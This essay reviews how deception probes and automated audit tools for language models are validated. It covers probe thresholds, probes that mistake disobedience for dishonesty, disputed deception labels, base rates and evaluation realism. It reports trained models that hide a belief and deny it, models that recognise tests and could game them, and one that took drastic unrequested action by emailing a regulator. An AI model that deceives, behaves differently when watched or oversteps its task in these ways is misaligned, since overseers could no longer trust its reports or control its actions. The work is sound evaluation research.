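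## Probes and automated test conversations: when the right answer is hard to establish

People can check an LLM judge by grading 30 answers themselves. A deception probe is harder to check, because someone who reads a false statement in a transcript often can't tell whether the model was lying, mistaken or playing a part. But some probes look for things people can recognise, and checking those probes can reveal a lot.

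### Training and testing a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled many of the training prompts as attacks or harmless. The probes used Gemini's activations at a middle layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers chose the threshold using a second set of prompts and measured the error rates on a third.

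The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks, but 99.1% of attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts full of computer code. The averaging probably explains the difference. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens the average is 1.5, but in one of 100,000 tokens it is −0.99. A probe that instead took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 3.0% of the long ones. Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

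The team found the fault because they knew which long prompts contained attacks. If they had tested the probe only on new short prompts, it would have looked good. High accuracy on held-out data (examples kept out of the training set) shows that a probe hasn't just memorised its training examples, but not which property it detects, because held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their accidental patterns.

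An older worry was that a probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes for parts of speech. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be number 17, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, while a small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model because the network was much better at memorising.

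*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a single random label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks also can't reveal when a probe is detecting a real but irrelevant feature, which has turned out to be the greater danger for deception probes.

### Testing a deception probe on other lies

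In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe that other researchers have since tested repeatedly. To train it, they told a model to be either honest or dishonest, then supplied the same true scientific fact as its reply in both cases, so even the "dishonest" examples contained no false statements. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot responses, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

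In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The drop means the corrected threshold was higher, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

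They then tried the method on new kinds of lie, training a fresh probe for each model. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was about 0.85 on models told to lie in a prompt, but 0.52 on models trained to hide something. One of these trained models treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

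The probe's scores were still somewhat informative. Given one lie and one honest response, the probe ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, down from 91%. An evaluator with labelled examples of the new lies could have set a better threshold, but evaluators want a deception probe mainly for lies they don't have examples of.

### What were the probes reading?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cause of such failures. They had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a character's false answers as lies, because the model gives the true answer when it isn't playing the character.

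The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.3 70B gave the true answer the more honest score. Guessing would produce 0.50.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney, trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
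| von Klinski, new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first test, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the prompt described a flat-earther. The second test removes this clue by placing both answers after the same prompt. In the last, the model is told to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but doesn't follow the instruction, while "[11]" follows it but is wrong. A score of 0.17 means the probe usually rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more honest. The probe seems to have learned to detect disobedience, probably because a model trained to be honest is normally disobeying when it lies.

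The new probe did better because its training data included questions where the model had been told to answer wrongly, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the data for that purpose. Its 0.98 with the characters is more impressive. But a probe can pass a test for every known confusion and still have an unknown one. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the instruction test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

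### Which examples are deceptive?

All these results depend on labels that someone could dispute. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether an example qualifies depends on what the model believes and intends, and the same words can fit several explanations.

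A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no goal involving what Alice believes.

Role-play is also ambiguous. In one popular test, the model plays a secret service agent who must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist isn't when writing fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues would count a similar falsehood as a lie, because it may mislead readers whatever the reason for it. A probe could therefore be valid for detecting statements that the model "knows"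 to be false but not for detecting attempts to deceive.

A prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its false statements about itself were sincere.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using cases where the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a detector that only noticed explicit talk of deception would score perfectly on these cases. Cooney and colleagues ran into this difficulty when an LLM judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, far ahead of the probes. The judge did so well partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

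Simpler mistakes, such as errors in the answer key, also matter. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review an existing set of multiple-choice "lies", and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of them. Some of the answers labeled as lies may therefore have been correct.

### Could an evaluator be entitled to trust the probe?

Wright's entitlements cover a presupposition only if checking it means relying on others that are no more secure. The presupposition that an LLM judge is valid seemed to fail this condition, because people can check the judge by grading answers themselves. The same presupposition about a deception probe more plausibly meets it.

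To test the probe, an evaluator needs examples of deception, and to label them they must establish that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing this is itself a form of lie detection. The evaluator can rely on the model's written reasoning if they assume it is faithful, or on its answers to a neutral prompt if they assume that changing the prompt doesn't change its beliefs. Either assumption needs support, which may be as doubtful as the probe.

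But some of these assumptions are safer than others. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model that denied knowing the user's gender chose the feminine form of the verb. The better of the two base models behaved as if it knew the user's gender in 78% of cases unlike those in its training. Such behavior is better evidence of a belief than an untested probe, though it doesn't prove one. Researchers can therefore check a probe meant to detect lies of this kind, so Wright's condition does not hold.

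The condition is more plausible for a capable model that deceives strategically and keeps its plans out of its written reasoning, because nobody has confirmed examples of such a model. Even so, an entitlement would be hard to defend. Wright holds that entitlement can't supply an idea of what a faculty detects, and researchers don't yet know whether many of these probes detect dishonesty or disobedience. The probes' poor results on unfamiliar lies are another reason for doubt that even a dogmatist about probes would have to answer.

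An evaluator can still use the probe for something less ambitious. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be useful alongside other tools. The weak hope only requires a probe to respond to something that often accompanies lying. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope but that the weak hope remains plausible.

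### When one case in 1,000 is real

Even a probe with low error rates may be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive conversations and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged conversations, or about 9%, are deceptive.

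| Share of conversations that are deceptive | Alarms that are right, if the probe flags 1% of honest conversations | Alarms that are right, if it flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

The probe in the middle column has a balanced accuracy of 97% in every row. That makes balanced accuracy suitable for comparing detectors, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether to believe an alarm. Researchers often test probes on sets that are about half deceptive, where nearly every alarm is right.

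When one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, an evaluator shouldn't believe that a flagged conversation is deceptive, but the probe is still very useful for choosing which conversations to read. Someone who reads the 1,094 flagged conversations will see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the other 98,906. An unflagged conversation has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being deceptive.

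The probe is much worse at measuring how common deception is, because the estimate depends heavily on how often the probe flags honest conversations. With the correction used for a judge's count, 1,094 alarms imply a deception rate of 0.1% if the probe flags 1% of honest conversations, about 0.2% if it flags 0.9%, and slightly less than zero if it flags 1.1%. Few tests are large enough to detect an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the share of honest conversations flagged.

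Developers who use probes on real traffic account for how rare attacks are. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on protecting Claude from misuse, reports tests of a probe set to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

A second method can then check the alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. Of the 1,094 alarms, about 86 real and 50 false ones remain, so about 63% of the remaining alarms are right. This works only if the second method doesn't repeat the probe's mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that a probe and a separate language-model classifier made more independent errors than two language-model classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of method.

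### Automated test conversations

Evaluators also look for deception by putting a model in situations that might provoke it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, an Anthropic tool that automates this with three language models. An auditor model receives a short instruction, such as to test for flattery, and invents a scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the model being tested (the target) tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript.

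The scores depend on both the judge and the auditor, and *Audit tools of the trade* found that they can be sensitive to the background material the auditor receives. Even a perfect judge could establish only what the target did in the test. To conclude anything about ordinary use, an evaluator must assume that the target would behave the same way there.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). They cite earlier work in which, in 17% to 21% of audits, some models said they suspected they were being tested. In their own experiment, they showed the target model a transcript of an audit and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%.

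They then had the auditor draft several versions of each message and revise them using the target's criticism. The audit now won 26% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The target's later ratings are a sensible measure of what it can notice, but not an independent measure of realism, because it helped choose the messages. Separate judges also found that the targets voiced less suspicion.

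The models behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harm, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 looked better than before, because much of its worrying behaviour had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and it didn't do this in the realistic scenarios. An unrealistic audit can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. This can happen without the model pretending, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely seem to game such tests. The scenarios may just be unlike ordinary use, in the same way that test prompts can be easier than the questions users ask.

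### Checking an audit without labels

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose a check for evaluators who have no reference labels. They built an audit tool and ran it on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. They asked whether it could distinguish ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, whether its scores depended more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and whether the scores stabilized when they repeated the audit.

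The tool passed the check, ranking an ordinary model above an altered one at least 89% of the time with the stronger auditors and judges. The target accounted for more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge, though both mattered. For ordinary models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was within about one point of it. Petri passed the same check.

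This check is better than testing for consistency alone, because a tool that gave random or constant scores would fail. It still uses some labels, since the researchers knew which models they had altered. But a tool that responded only to refusals would also pass, and it might miss a model that refuses politely and lies about something else. Gautam and colleagues say their check doesn't establish safety in actual use. It supports comparisons between models under the same auditor, judge and scenarios, and an evaluator needs other evidence to call either model safe.

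### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* offers a way to weigh these kinds of evidence. An evaluator assigns prior probabilities to several hypotheses about how a model produces its behaviour, then estimates how likely the test result would be under each one. That likelihood also depends on auxiliary factors, which affect performance but aren't what the evaluator wants to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but does badly in an exam because of nerves. The evaluator has to average over these factors, weighting each by its probability.

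The account concerns abilities, but the same reasoning applies to good behaviour. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a steady model passes 95% of audits whether or not it recognises them, while a test-wise model passes every audit it recognises but only 40% of the others. A model then passes ten audits in a row.

| Chance that the model recognises an audit | Chance that a test-wise model passes one audit | Ten passes multiply the odds that the model is steady by |
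|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 139 |
| 90% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Either, equally likely | 76% | 2.2 |

Ten passes are strong evidence if the evaluator knows that the model recognises few audits, but weak evidence if the evaluator doesn't know whether it recognises 30% or 90% of them. More audits of the same kind can't make up for that uncertainty, since even 100 passes in a row would multiply the odds only by about six.

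*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that behavioural tests work well for people because we know a lot about how human minds work and about factors such as attention and motivation. We know much less about language models, so very different hypotheses can predict the same behaviour. Evidence about a model's internal workings can distinguish between these hypotheses when behaviour can't.

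A probe's score does not necessarily outweigh an audit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence about what a model's activations encode from evidence about what the model uses, and a probe provides only the first kind. To get the second, researchers have to intervene, as *Position* (2026) recommends, for instance by altering the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. Other factors can also affect a probe's score. If disobedience raises the score as much as dishonesty does, a high score hardly favours one explanation over the other.

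More access to a model's internals doesn't always help either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four language models. They started with only the text of the replies, then added word probabilities, then hidden layers. Adding one hidden layer made an important difference, but further layers didn't always improve results on kinds of lie missing from the training data.

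*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the Bayesian account. It argues that methods that match internal patterns to everyday mental concepts are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in demanding tests of behaviour across realistic settings. This seems right for probes, since researchers need behaviour to label the training examples and interpret the scores. The Bayesian account is also right that behaviour alone may not distinguish a model that behaves consistently from one that recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.

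An evaluator can use both probes and automated test conversations. A high probe score during a failed audit is better evidence of deception than either result alone, provided that something other than deception didn't cause both. For example, an invented scenario can lead the model to role-play, which can produce both a false statement and a misleading probe score.
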